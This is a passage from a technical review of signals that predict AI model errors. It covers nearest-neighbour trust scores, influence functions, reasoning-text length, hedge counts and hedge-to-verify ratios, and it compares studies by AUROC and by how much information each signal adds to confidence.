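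Adding a distance can also make error detection worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and fitted two logistic regressions to predict its errors. The first used the largest softmax probability and the entropy of all ten probabilities. The second also used the distance to the predicted class's centroid, which is the average of that class's correctly classified examples in the network's last layer.

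| Error predictor | AUROC | Brier score | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | 0.822 | – | 48 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 0.0533 | 8 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 0.0535 | 34 |

This comparison is properly nested, and adding a predictor can't reduce the information available, so the fall in AUROC reflects how the regression used the distance. Gogulapati suggests, without testing it, that the regression's functional form caused the fall. Confidence scores of 0.999 and 0.99999 differ by less than 0.001, so they contribute almost equally to a weighted sum, and the distance then determines their order. Their log-odds, 6.9 and 11.5, are far apart, so a regression on log-odds might have preserved the ranking by confidence.

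The Brier scores were nearly identical, so the distance probably hardly changed the quality of the probability forecasts, even though it badly disrupted their order. The result comes from one network and one training run, with only 76 errors for fitting the regressions. A centroid is also a cruder summary of a class than its nearest examples.

### Influence on the prediction

Influence functions are meant to identify the training examples that strongly affected a prediction, which are not necessarily the ones most similar to the input. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, they estimate how the prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more during training. This avoids retraining the model without each example in turn.

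Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use a measure that takes less compute. They compute the gradient of the loss for a training example and for a test case, which shows how each would change the model's weights, and take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A training example is helpful if the cosine is positive, because learning from it also reduces the loss on the test case, and harmful if the cosine is negative. Bacha and George use the harmful examples to trace the causes of misclassifications.

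Influence scores can't be used directly to predict errors, because the loss on the test case depends on its true label. An error predictor would have to use the predicted label instead, which changes what influence measures. With the predicted label, the gradient of the loss with respect to each raw score in a two-class model with confidence C has size 1 − C. It falls from 0.20 at confidence 0.80 to 0.01 at 0.99. Influence scores that keep the gradient's size would therefore partly repeat the confidence score.

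The cosine ignores the gradients' sizes. For the last layer's weights in a two-class model, it equals the similarity between the two cases' features, with the sign flipped if the training label doesn't match the prediction. In this case, influence is another measure of neighbour agreement. The two could differ more in models with many classes or when the gradients cover earlier layers.

No published study seems to have tested whether influence scores predict test errors beyond what confidence predicts. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) names finding mislabelled training data and selecting data for training as the two standard benchmarks for such methods. For example, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset and ranked each training example by its influence on its own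 loss. Checking examples in this order repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss first. This task resembles error prediction, but it involves checking labels that may be wrong, and a new case has no label to check.

Similarly, the "errors" in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) are faulty training examples. The paper reports that influence scores are very noisy between examples of different classes and much more stable within a class. This is discouraging for predicting model errors, where the most useful evidence is often a training example from another class.

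Comparing a model's internal representations may be a better starting point than influence functions for language models as well. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested whether each method could find training examples of the same class as a given case. Influence functions were less accurate on all three benchmarks.

### The score and the examples people see

A trust score of 1.5 arguably isn't an explanation, because it doesn't show which X-rays were nearby or what they had in common with the new one. With deep k-nearest neighbours, the score is closer to an explanation, because the method calculates credibility by counting the labels of examples that a user could inspect, though the count still leaves out details in the images.

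In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed people an image, the model's label and its confidence, and asked them to judge whether the label was right. Some people also saw training examples themselves, the three most similar images from the predicted class. Because all three came from that class, they couldn't show whether the image's nearest neighbours had other labels, which is the main signal in the trust score. The examples also came without distances, so people had to spot differences for themselves, such as the birds in the three pictures having a different beak from the bird being classified.

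| Information | Right judgements, ImageNet | Right judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Image, label and confidence | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| The same, with three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Everyone had seen three random training images from the predicted class before each question. The comparison is therefore between similar examples and typical ones, which makes it a fairly strict control. With at least 30 people per group, the margin of error on the ImageNet gain is about 3.6 points, roughly the size of the gain. The decline on dog breeds was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most people know less about dog breeds than about everyday objects, so they may not have recognised the differences that mattered.

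The choice of images makes the confidence score look unusually weak. Among the unaltered images, the researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong predictions at high, medium and low confidence, so the score contained almost no information about errors. A third of all images were adversarial, and the model got all of them wrong. In normal use, where confidence is informative, the examples might help less. On unaltered dog images, weighted to match their normal frequencies, a rule of accepting every label with a confidence of at least 0.50 was right 81% of the time, and people who saw the confidence score did worse.

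A trust score and a set of similar images therefore need separate tests, even when both come from the same neighbour search. A researcher could measure what the images add by giving all participants the confidence score and the trust score, but showing the images to only half of them.

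## The length of reasoning text

Length is the easiest number to compute from reasoning text, because it requires no access to the model's internals and nobody has to read the text. Longer text might signal an error because hard questions take more steps and models get more of them wrong. A model may also write more when an attempt goes badly, because it tries alternatives and rechecks its work. Suppose a model usually multiplies 17 by 24 in 200 tokens, but on one attempt gets 398, rechecks, gets 408, rechecks again and stops after 900 tokens. The question hasn't changed, so the extra 700 tokens are evidence about this attempt.

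If the length of reasoning text only indicates how hard the question is, a difficulty estimate based on the question alone could replace it. If length also indicates that an attempt is bad, it can help someone choose between several answers to the same question.

### Adding length to stated confidence

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested length on six open reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six were made by training Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, further on reasoning. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. Most were multiple-choice questions on medicine, science and general knowledge, but two datasets asked for short written answers.

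Averaged over the datasets, length alone had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.76 for the reasoning models, depending on the model and prompt, and 0.56 to 0.63 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 models. (Althoubi summarises these results as 0.62 to 0.79 and 0.56 to 0.60, but 0.79 appears to be the highest average for length combined with stated confidence.)

The combined results say more about added information. The models stated their confidence as a phrase such as "highly likely", as a number from 0 to 100, or as a number after listing five guesses. Devic and colleagues put length and stated confidence on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and added them. These are the average AUROCs for the four larger reasoning models:

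| Form of stated confidence | Stated confidence | Length | Sum | Gain from adding length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | 0.685 | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.061 |
| Number | 0.740 | 0.721 | 0.763 | 0.023 |
| Number after five guesses | 0.729 | 0.706 | 0.758 | 0.029 |

The sum beat stated confidence in 112 of the 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. In the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, adding length changed the average AUROC by between −0.010 and +0.012.

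Equal weights may understate what length can add. One dataset asks whether a person described in census data earns more than a certain amount. On these questions, the length of one model's reasoning text had an AUROC of 0.56 and its stated number had 0.73, but their equally weighted sum had 0.69. A fitted regression could have given length less weight.

However, stated confidence is a weak baseline, and adding length helped most where stated confidence was weakest. Devic and colleagues also report the log-probability of the whole generated text, which did slightly better than length in two reasoning models (0.744 against 0.728, and 0.711 against 0.693). That score is a sum over tokens, so it already depends on length. They did not test whether combining it with length improves on the score alone.

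Devic and colleagues come closest to a strictly conditional comparison in a chart that groups one model's answers by stated confidence and length. At any given confidence level, accuracy still varied with length. But the chart pools all ten datasets, and the model's accuracy on them ranged from 46% to 90%. If the harder datasets also drew longer responses, length would partly indicate which dataset a question came from. The AUROCs in the table avoid this problem because the researchers computed them separately for each dataset before averaging.

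### Difficulty, training and forking tokens

To control for difficulty, Devic and colleagues used 10,000 mathematics problems that a language model had sorted into difficulty levels. Correct responses were longer on harder problems, but length still predicted errors better than chance within each level. This control is fairly crude, because problems at the same level can still differ in difficulty, and a problem that one language model rates as hard may be easy for another. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure of difficulty might track length more closely.

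Training could also create a link between length and error. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, generates several responses to each question and makes the better ones more likely. It divides each reward or penalty by the response's length, so it discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For example, a penalty of 1 becomes 0.001 per token for a 1,000-token response and 0.00025 per token for a 4,000-token response.

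Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so length can become more informative without this bias. But both increases were only about 0.03. For OpenThinker2, one of the larger reasoning models, length had an AUROC 0.14 higher than for the ordinary model when both stated their confidence as a number. OpenThinker2 was trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and may have picked up a length bias from it. The GRPO experiment doesn't show how much of the larger increase would remain without such a bias.

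Devic and colleagues' own explanation centres on forking tokens, which tend to appear where the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread, so the text could easily have gone another way. For each dataset, they found the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy at the points where they appeared, and counted these tokens in each response. One model's list included "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", but also "Yeah" and "Plus".

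In two reasoning models, the median rank correlation between the count and length was well above 0.8. For OpenThinker2, the average AUROC was 0.728 for length, 0.738 for the count and 0.739 for their sum, so each adds very little to the other. This fits the idea that uncertain models branch more and therefore write more. But longer texts contain more of most common words regardless of why they are longer, and Althoubi found that one model's count of hedging words performed below chance once it was residualised on length.

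### Length without reasoning training

Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training fundamentally changes the relation between length and correctness. Althoubi disputes this in a single-author preprint. The study uses the Qwen3 models described earlier, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights, along with two Olmo-3 models trained to reason and two Gemma-3 models with no reasoning training. Three of the five benchmarks are competition mathematics with open-ended answers, and the other two are multiple-choice tests.

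On MATH-500, the largest benchmark, length had these AUROCs:

| Model | Reasoning | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | never trained | 0.929 |
| Olmo-3 7B | trained | 0.897 |
| Gemma-3 12B | never trained | 0.893 |
| Qwen3 8B | on | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 32B | on | 0.865 |
| Olmo-3 32B | trained | 0.857 |
| Qwen3 32B | off | 0.854 |
| Qwen3 8B | off | 0.838 |

The average was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it, and a model with no reasoning training came first. Length can therefore predict errors well without reasoning training. The models without reasoning still write out their working, though. Qwen3 8B averaged about 1,200 tokens per problem with reasoning off and 5,250 with it on.

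Althoubi treats the two groups as indistinguishable, but in the comparison at fixed weights, which is the main strength of the design, switching reasoning on raised the AUROC slightly, by 0.030 at 8 billion parameters and 0.011 at 32 billion. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences, so they may be due to chance.

Althoubi proposes that answer format explains why the two studies differ. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice, similar to Devic and colleagues' results. On this account, length varies widely between easy and hard mathematics problems, even in ordinary models, but varies little on multiple-choice questions.

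Variation in length is a plausible explanation, but answer format may not cause that variation. All of Althoubi's open-ended problems are mathematics, so the study can't separate the effect of format from that of subject. Devic and colleagues' trivia questions are open-ended but not mathematical, and reasoning training made a large difference to how well length predicted errors on them. When the models stated confidence as a number, the AUROC of length was 0.61 for the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model and 0.84 for OpenThinker2. Ordinary models may have little to write about a trivia question, whether or not they know the answer. In a comparison with another reasoning model, the same ordinary model's trivia responses averaged 886 characters when wrong and 755 when right, while the reasoning model's averaged 4,601 and 2,666.

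Lucky guesses also lower the AUROC on multiple-choice tests. Althoubi's ceiling on AUROC applies to length as much as to any other signal from the model's output. It ranges from 0.735 to 0.927 on the four-option science test, but is at least 0.98 on the ten-option test, where it matters little.

### Responses that never finish

Responses that reach the token limit are among the longest, and they may have no answer. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens per response, which was enough for nearly all of MATH-500. But on AIME, a harder set of competition problems, Qwen3 8B with reasoning on gave no answer in 7.8% of its responses. It was right in 72.2%, so missing answers made up about 28% of its errors.

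Length easily detects these errors, but so does checking whether the response contains an answer. If length had an AUROC of 0.85 on such data and every response with a missing answer were longer than all the correct ones, the AUROC for the remaining errors would be about 0.79. Devic and colleagues limited the models to 4,096 tokens in their main tests, and their main results don't separate out responses that reached the limit.

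In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by excluding truncated responses and those with no readable answer. They tested three newer reasoning models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, on four benchmarks covering mathematics, graduate-level subjects and trivia. Length had an average AUROC of 0.686, which means that the right response was longer in nearly a third of the pairs of one right and one wrong response. Even so, length did about as well as semantic entropy (0.678), which measures how much the meaning varies between ten sampled answers and takes far more computation.

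### Holding length fixed

Braun and colleagues also measured how well each score works among responses of similar length. They sorted responses into ten equal groups by token count, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results:

| Score | All responses | Similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR (sensitivity to small changes in the weights) | 0.696 | 0.602 |
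| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average next-token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |

Length hardly varies within a group, so the fall in the first row is not evidence against it. The other rows show how well confidence scores predict errors at a given length. Testing whether length adds information beyond confidence requires grouping responses by confidence and measuring how well length predicts errors within each group.

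In the table, semantic entropy's AUROC fell by only 0.018 when length was held nearly fixed, which suggests that most of its ability to rank errors does not come from length. If the two scores were normally distributed and unrelated within the right answers and within the wrong answers, combining them would give an AUROC of about 0.75. Braun and colleagues' main results do not include this combination.

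Althoubi's data suggest a smaller gain. In the linear predictor with six signals, fitted on MATH-500 with all signals on the same scale, agreement had a weight of 0.83 to 1.97 and length had a weight of −0.02 to 0.54. On new benchmarks, the six signals together did no better than agreement alone. Althoubi did not test agreement and length as a pair, but a large gain from adding length seems unlikely. The evidence that length adds information is therefore good when the baseline is stated confidence, but weak when it is agreement.

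Braun and colleagues also tested length by intervention, keeping the question and answer fixed while lengthening the reasoning with filler unrelated to the task. Since the answer is the same, the error indicator can't change, and any change in a confidence score comes from the filler. For example, if 1,000 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.3, adding 1,000 tokens of filler with an average of 0.1 raises total entropy from 300 to 400, which makes the answer look less reliable, but lowers average entropy from 0.3 to 0.2, which makes it look more reliable.

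This experiment tests how sensitive a score is to length, not whether natural differences in length predict errors. Length helps predict errors only because whatever normally makes a model write more is also associated with errors. A developer who tells a model to be brief, or trains it to use a fixed number of tokens, could make length a weaker predictor without changing the model's accuracy.

### Hard questions and failed attempts

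None of these AUROCs shows whether a longer attempt is worse than a shorter attempt at the same question. It could even be better, as in this invented example with ten attempts at each of two questions:

| Question | Shorter attempts | Longer attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 tokens, 4 of 5 right | 2,000 tokens, 5 of 5 right |
| Hard | 6,000 tokens, 0 of 5 right | 8,000 tokens, 2 of 5 right |

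Across all 20 attempts, length predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.78. Within each question, the AUROC is about 0.2, because the longer attempts are right more often.

Devic and colleagues generated one response per question, so they couldn't compare responses to the same question. Their difficulty levels only partly substitute for that comparison. Althoubi generated eight responses per question and Braun and colleagues generated three, which would allow the comparison, but neither study reports it in its main results. None of the three studies includes a control that predicts errors from the question alone.

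Althoubi's voting experiment comes closest to a within-question test. One of its methods gave shorter responses more weight, but no weighted vote significantly beat a plain majority. Across all the weighting methods, the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between short and long attempts.

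## The wording of reasoning text

Two 900-token responses can read very differently. One may work steadily through 17 × 24 and check the result, while the other is full of "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". Counting such words takes almost as little computation as measuring length and needs no access to the model's internals. The count doesn't show whether the argument is valid; a person or verifier has to follow the steps to check that.

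The usual candidates for wording that predicts errors are hedges, which express doubt, and self-corrections, which mark a change in the reasoning. Researchers classify some words differently. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, count "wait" as a self-correction, while Althoubi counts it as a hedge. Results for "hedges" can therefore partly reflect rechecking.

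### Text written while judging confidence

Moran and Whiting asked language models whether they could answer a question without extra help. They tested whether the text a model wrote before its yes-or-no answer predicted its errors better than the yes-or-no answer itself. For each benchmark, they picked a model with typical accuracy and confidence and asked it the confidence question 20 times. They used the share of yes answers, or yes-rate, as its confidence score.

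The alternative was a logistic regression with 40 features, trained and tested on separate questions from the same benchmark. Nineteen features describe the question, such as its length, reading level and whether it contains mathematical notation. The other 21 describe the text the model wrote while judging its confidence. These include its length, hedges, self-corrections, digits, causal words such as "because", and a list of words that earlier research had linked to wrong answers, such as "stuck" and "guess".

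These are the AUROCs. The last column averages the yes-or-no judgements of all the models in the study, up to 20 of them.

| Benchmark | Model | Yes-rate | Question features | Question and text features | All models' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.788 | 0.532 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.630 |
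| SciCode (scientific programming) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.657 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.619 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD without the passages | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD without the passages | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.683 | 0.751 |

The regression beat the yes-rate on LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro, and on SQuAD with Claude 3 Haiku. It did worse on SciCode, on Omni-MATH and on SQuAD with GPT-4o. Moran and Whiting conclude that what models write contains information about their chances of success that their yes-or-no answers don't reflect.

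The regression didn't include the yes-rate, so the experiment compares the 40 features with the yes-rate and doesn't measure what the text adds to confidence. If the features beat the yes-rate by enough, they must add some information, because otherwise they couldn't predict errors better than the best use of the yes-rate. But the comparison doesn't show how much they add, or whether that information came from the text or the question. On LegalBench, the yes-rate was slightly worse than chance, and features of the question alone beat it by 0.188. On MATH and MMLU-Pro, the question features alone did as well as the yes-rate.

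The two middle columns do form a nested comparison, but the baseline has no confidence score. Adding the text to the question features raised the AUROC in six of the seven rows, by 0.055 to 0.181. To measure what the text adds to the yes-rate, a researcher would include the yes-rate in both regressions and compare their log loss.

Length may account for some of that increase. In a regression that also included the text of the answer, the length of the confidence-judging text had the largest coefficient, and longer text was associated with wrong answers. A regression with only the question features and length would show how much of the increase comes from the other 20 features.

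Pooled confidence, in the last column of the table, is also a strong baseline. It beat the regression in five of the seven rows, which suggests that much of what predicts a model's errors is how hard the question is for models in general. The regression also has an advantage over the yes-rate, because it was fitted to labelled answers from the same benchmark. When Moran and Whiting trained a classifier on the text features from one benchmark and tested it on another, the AUROC was mostly close to 0.5. The exceptions were transfers between the two mathematics benchmarks (0.64 and 0.68) and from SQuAD to LegalBench (0.67).

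The text in the table came from a separate request, so it isn't the reasoning behind the answer. Moran and Whiting also computed the same 21 features from the answer text. Combined with the question features, these reached 0.858 on SciCode and 0.754 on Omni-MATH, where the confidence-judging text had failed. Adding the confidence-judging text lowered the SciCode figure to 0.731, likely because of overfitting, with 61 features and at most 421 problems.

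None of the models in the table was trained to reason at length, and most date from 2024. Reasoning models in the same study often tried to solve the problem first when asked for their confidence. Their confidence-judging text would then contain an attempt at the answer, and its wording might predict errors for different reasons.

### Removing length from hedge counts

Like a count of forking tokens, a raw count of hedges partly reflects the length of the text. Researchers can remove that part by residualising, which means fitting a line that predicts the number of hedges from the number of tokens, then replacing each count with how far it is above or below the line.

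Suppose the line predicts one hedge per 100 tokens. A response of 2,000 tokens with 26 hedges has six more than expected, so its residual is +6. A response of 5,000 tokens with 44 hedges has a residual of −6. The longer response looks more doubtful by raw count, but it has fewer hedges than the line predicts for its length.

Althoubi applied this to the reasoning study described earlier. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedges had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after residualising on length. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts work because they track length, and explains Devic and colleagues' result with forking tokens the same way.

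Dividing the number of hedges by the number of tokens is a weaker correction for length. In Althoubi's data, it reduced the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.611. This hedge density can still depend on length if hedging becomes more frequent as a text goes on. If a 1,000-token response typically has 10 hedges and a 5,000-token response has 90, the density rises from 10 to 18 per 1,000 tokens, so a high density partly indicates a long text. That may account for some of the gap between 0.611 and 0.474.

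The 0.474 comes from one model on one benchmark, and the straight-line fit behind it may be too simple. According to Althoubi, the paper that proposed this kind of correction for uncertainty scores warned that a straight line might not be enough for multi-step reasoning. If hedging levels off in very long texts, a straight line predicts too many hedges there. Wrong answers tend to be long, so their residuals would come out too low, which could push the AUROC below 0.5.

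Residualising is also a narrower test than measuring added information. A residual with an AUROC of 0.5 could still help predict errors if extra hedges went with wrong answers in short texts and right answers in long ones. Althoubi removed the effect of length but not of confidence. The evidence on confidence comes from the six-signal predictor, which included hedging and did no better than agreement alone on new benchmarks.

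### Hedging at equal length on other tasks

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found a difference in hedging that did remain after controlling for length. The study reanalysed reasoning text from six open models on two tasks, H-ARC (visual puzzles that require working out a rule and drawing a grid) and Cortes (yes-or-no questions about relations between things). Wang regressed each feature of the text on whether the answer was correct, the logarithm of the text's length, the model and the item.

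Each model attempted each puzzle once, so the regression compares different models' attempts at the same puzzle, after adjusting for how much each model hedges in general. This controls for difficulty much more tightly than sorting problems into difficulty levels.

| Feature of the text | H-ARC, wrong minus right | Cortes, wrong minus right |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 1,000 characters | +0.435 (p = 0.0007) | +0.817 (p = 0.33) |
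| Self-corrections per 1,000 characters | +0.0018 (p = 0.15) | +0.0021 (p = 0.16) |
| Share of repeated five-word sequences | −0.016 (p = 0.09) | +0.074 (p < 0.0001) |
| Different words as a share of all words | +0.004 (p = 0.006) | −0.041 (p = 0.001) |

On H-ARC, a wrong attempt of 10,000 characters contained about four more hedges than a right attempt of the same length. On Cortes, the estimated difference was larger but much less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to +2.45. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, so the result is compatible with either no relation or a strong one.

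Self-corrections did not significantly predict errors on either task. Wang counted only explicit phrases such as "scratch that" and "ignore that", and classed "wait" as a hedge. The tiny coefficients suggest that models rarely write the explicit phrases, so the result doesn't rule out a link between errors and self-corrections phrased in other ways.

Repetition was associated with errors on Cortes but, if anything, with success on H-ARC. An error predictor trained on one of these tasks would therefore weight repetition in the wrong direction on the other.

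Wang's results and Althoubi's don't necessarily conflict. Models got about 85% of the H-ARC attempts wrong, whereas Qwen3-8B got most of MATH-500 right, and hedging may mean something different when a model fails most of the time. Althoubi also measured how well a residual ranks answers to different problems, while Wang tested for an average difference with the item held fixed. A highly significant average difference can still be too small to rank individual answers well. Wang reports no AUROC and doesn't include a confidence score in the regressions.

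### Hedges set against checks

A model that writes "maybe 398" and then substitutes the answer back has dealt with its doubt. A model that writes "maybe 398" and moves on has not. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, turn this idea into a hedge-to-verify ratio:

ratio = number of hedges / (number of checking phrases + 1)

The ratio is the number of hedges divided by one more than the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check". Six hedges and two checking phrases give a ratio of 2, while six hedges and five checking phrases give 1. Adding 1 prevents division by zero when there are no checking phrases.

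The wording that signals doubt differs between models, so Pandey and colleagues built a word list for each model. They used several language models to generate words for doubting and for checking. They then collected 90 pieces of reasoning text from the model under test and kept phrases of up to three words that appeared in at least nine of them. A text encoder sorted these phrases into hedges, checks and neither, based on how close each phrase was in meaning to the two sets of generated words. The procedure needs no labelled answers, but Pandey and colleagues chose the cut-offs for each model by inspection.

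They tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, which makes 21 runs. Four of the models showed their full reasoning text. The other three were commercial models that show only a summary of it. They combined two scores with the same equally weighted sum that Devic and colleagues used. The table gives average AUROCs:

| Score | All 21 runs | Full reasoning text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
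| Length | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence and length | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Stated confidence and ratio | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |

Adding the ratio to stated confidence raised the AUROC by 0.044 (p < 0.001). This directly tests whether wording improves the ranking of errors beyond a confidence score, and it is the clearest positive result for wording. However, AUROC measures ranking, not the bits of information that wording adds, and stated confidence is a weak baseline that length also improved on.

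Length alone provided about two-thirds of the same gain. Over all 21 runs, the ratio's lead over length was 0.014 and not significant (p = 0.15). The lead was significant for full reasoning text (p = 0.026), but length did slightly better for summaries. The main comparison doesn't include a score that combines the ratio, confidence and length, which would show whether the ratio adds anything to a baseline of confidence and length. It also doesn't combine the ratio with semantic entropy or with agreement between samples.

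The ratio of hedges to checks still depends partly on text length, because 1 is added to the number of checks. If a text with six hedges and two checks doubles in length and in both counts, its ratio rises from 6/3 = 2 to 12/5 = 2.4.

### Text with no hedges at all

In *SELFDOUBT*, 25.4% of the 5,455 responses had reasoning text with no hedge, and 96.1% of those answers were right. Accuracy over all responses was about 80.5%, so answers whose reasoning contained at least one hedge were right about 75% of the time. From these figures, knowing whether the text contains a hedge provides about 0.05 bits of information about errors, before accounting for confidence.

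Pooling the runs probably inflates that figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast produced 60% of the hedge-free texts, so a missing hedge partly indicates which model wrote the answer. Within most models, hedge-free answers were still very accurate, ranging from 90.3% for Qwen3 4B to 98.1% for Claude. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only seven hedge-free texts, four of them with correct answers.

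Length may explain part of this effect too. If hedges occurred at random, averaging one per 500 tokens, 61% of 250-token texts would contain none, compared with only 0.7% of 2,500-token texts. A rule that accepts hedge-free text would then mostly accept short text. In line with this, hedge-free text was twice as common among the summaries (35.4%) as among the full texts (17.7%). A fair test would compare the rule with one that accepts the shortest quarter of each model's responses, and with one that accepts the quarter with the highest stated confidence.

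Pandey and colleagues also checked the 54 hedge-free answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong. They attributed 30 to faulty answer keys or formatting and 16 to ambiguous questions, which left eight real errors and an accuracy of 99.4%. But they checked only apparent errors in the hedge-free group. Some hedged answers must have been marked wrong for the same reasons, and some answers marked right may be wrong. The 99.4% can't be compared with the 75% because only the 99.4% was corrected.

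### Wording that changes the confidence score

Wording can also matter because it affects the confidence score. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, counted every sequence of one to five words in the reasoning text of nine models. They then used the counts in two separate regressions, one to predict the probability each model gave its chosen answer and the other to predict whether that answer was right.

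Hedges didn't always appear with low confidence. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Qwen, "maybe", "perhaps" and phrases containing "wait" tended to appear with a higher answer probability, while "double check" and "make mistake" tended to appear with a lower one. The single words most strongly linked to high confidence had coefficients of zero in the regression for accuracy.

A phrase that raises confidence without changing accuracy can't predict errors by itself, but it could help predict them when combined with the confidence score. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of easy questions, where its confidence is normally 0.9, and on 40% of hard ones, where its confidence is normally 0.6. A phrase that appears equally often on both raises these scores to 0.99 and 0.9. Among answers with a confidence of 0.9, those with the phrase are then on hard questions and wrong 40% of the time, while those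 without it are on easy questions and wrong 10% of the time. Ozaki and colleagues ran the two regressions separately and didn't combine wording and confidence to predict errors, so it is unknown whether real phrases behave like this.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. They report better calibration without a loss of accuracy, but this summary is too generous. Accuracy rose from 27% to 50% in Qwen 2.5 but fell from 62% to 25% in the DeepSeek-R1 version based on Llama. The AUROC of the answer probability rose in six models and fell in three.

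An instruction about wording can therefore change the answers too, and an error predictor fitted to the old wording may no longer work. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their ratio. A prompt that discourages hedging, or a model that writes "let me verify" without checking anything, could distort the ratio, and they haven't tested by how much.

### Hedges in final answers

In the reasoning, "maybe" often introduces an idea that the model goes on to test, whereas a hedge in the final answer, such as "I think it was 1912", indicates how far the user should rely on the date. A hedge in the answer is close to an unprompted statement of confidence, so a researcher could reasonably count it as part of C instead of E.

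In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied these unprompted hedges in five open models. They asked 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once with the main reference removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Human raters marked each answer as right, wrong or an abstention, and noted whether it was hedged ("I think", "might"), plain or emphatic ("definitely").

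Most wrong answers contained no hedge, though hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%). Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. But so few answers contained a hedge that the three-level rating reached an AUROC of only 0.56. By these figures, the presence of a hedge provides about 0.02 bits of information about whether an answer is wrong.

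Questions with a missing reference are a hard test because a model that answers one has to choose the person or place itself. The models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of these cases. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, versus 39.1% on the full questions. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to the full ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

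The raters' judgements of hedging warrant some caution because their agreement was at first only moderate, with a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then reread the definitions, scored the hedging again, and agreed completely.

Sadi and colleagues couldn't test whether hedges add information to a confidence score, because the service they used returned no token probabilities and they didn't ask the models to state their confidence. They also ran the reasoning models at the lowest setting and turned reasoning off in the others. Their results are therefore weak evidence about hedges in long reasoning text. About 17% of the final answers in their study contained a hedge, compared with 82% of the full reasoning texts in *SELFDOUBT* that contained at least one.

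## Verifiers that see the reasoning and verifiers that see only the answer

A verifier is a model that scores whether a proposed answer is right. It may see only the question and the answer, or it may also read the reasoning text and evaluate the argument, which a count of hedges can't do. If a verifier that reads the text predicts errors well, its accuracy may come from the text or from what the verifier had already learned about the subject.

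### The four-cell experiment

To settle this, the same verifier would score the same answers twice, first without the reasoning text and then with it. An error predictor would then estimate the risk of error from each score, once using the score alone and once adding the model's confidence, which gives four conditions.

Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and half 0.6, with 10% and 40% of them wrong. Without the text, the verifier rejects a quarter of each half. At 0.9, 25% of the rejected answers and 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. At 0.6, the figures are 70% and 30%. With the text, the verifier gives the same verdicts but also lowers its score when the text contains many hedges, which in this example happens exactly when the confidence is 0.6. The cells show the average log loss in bits:

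| The error predictor receives | Verifier without reasoning | Verifier with reasoning | Gain from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
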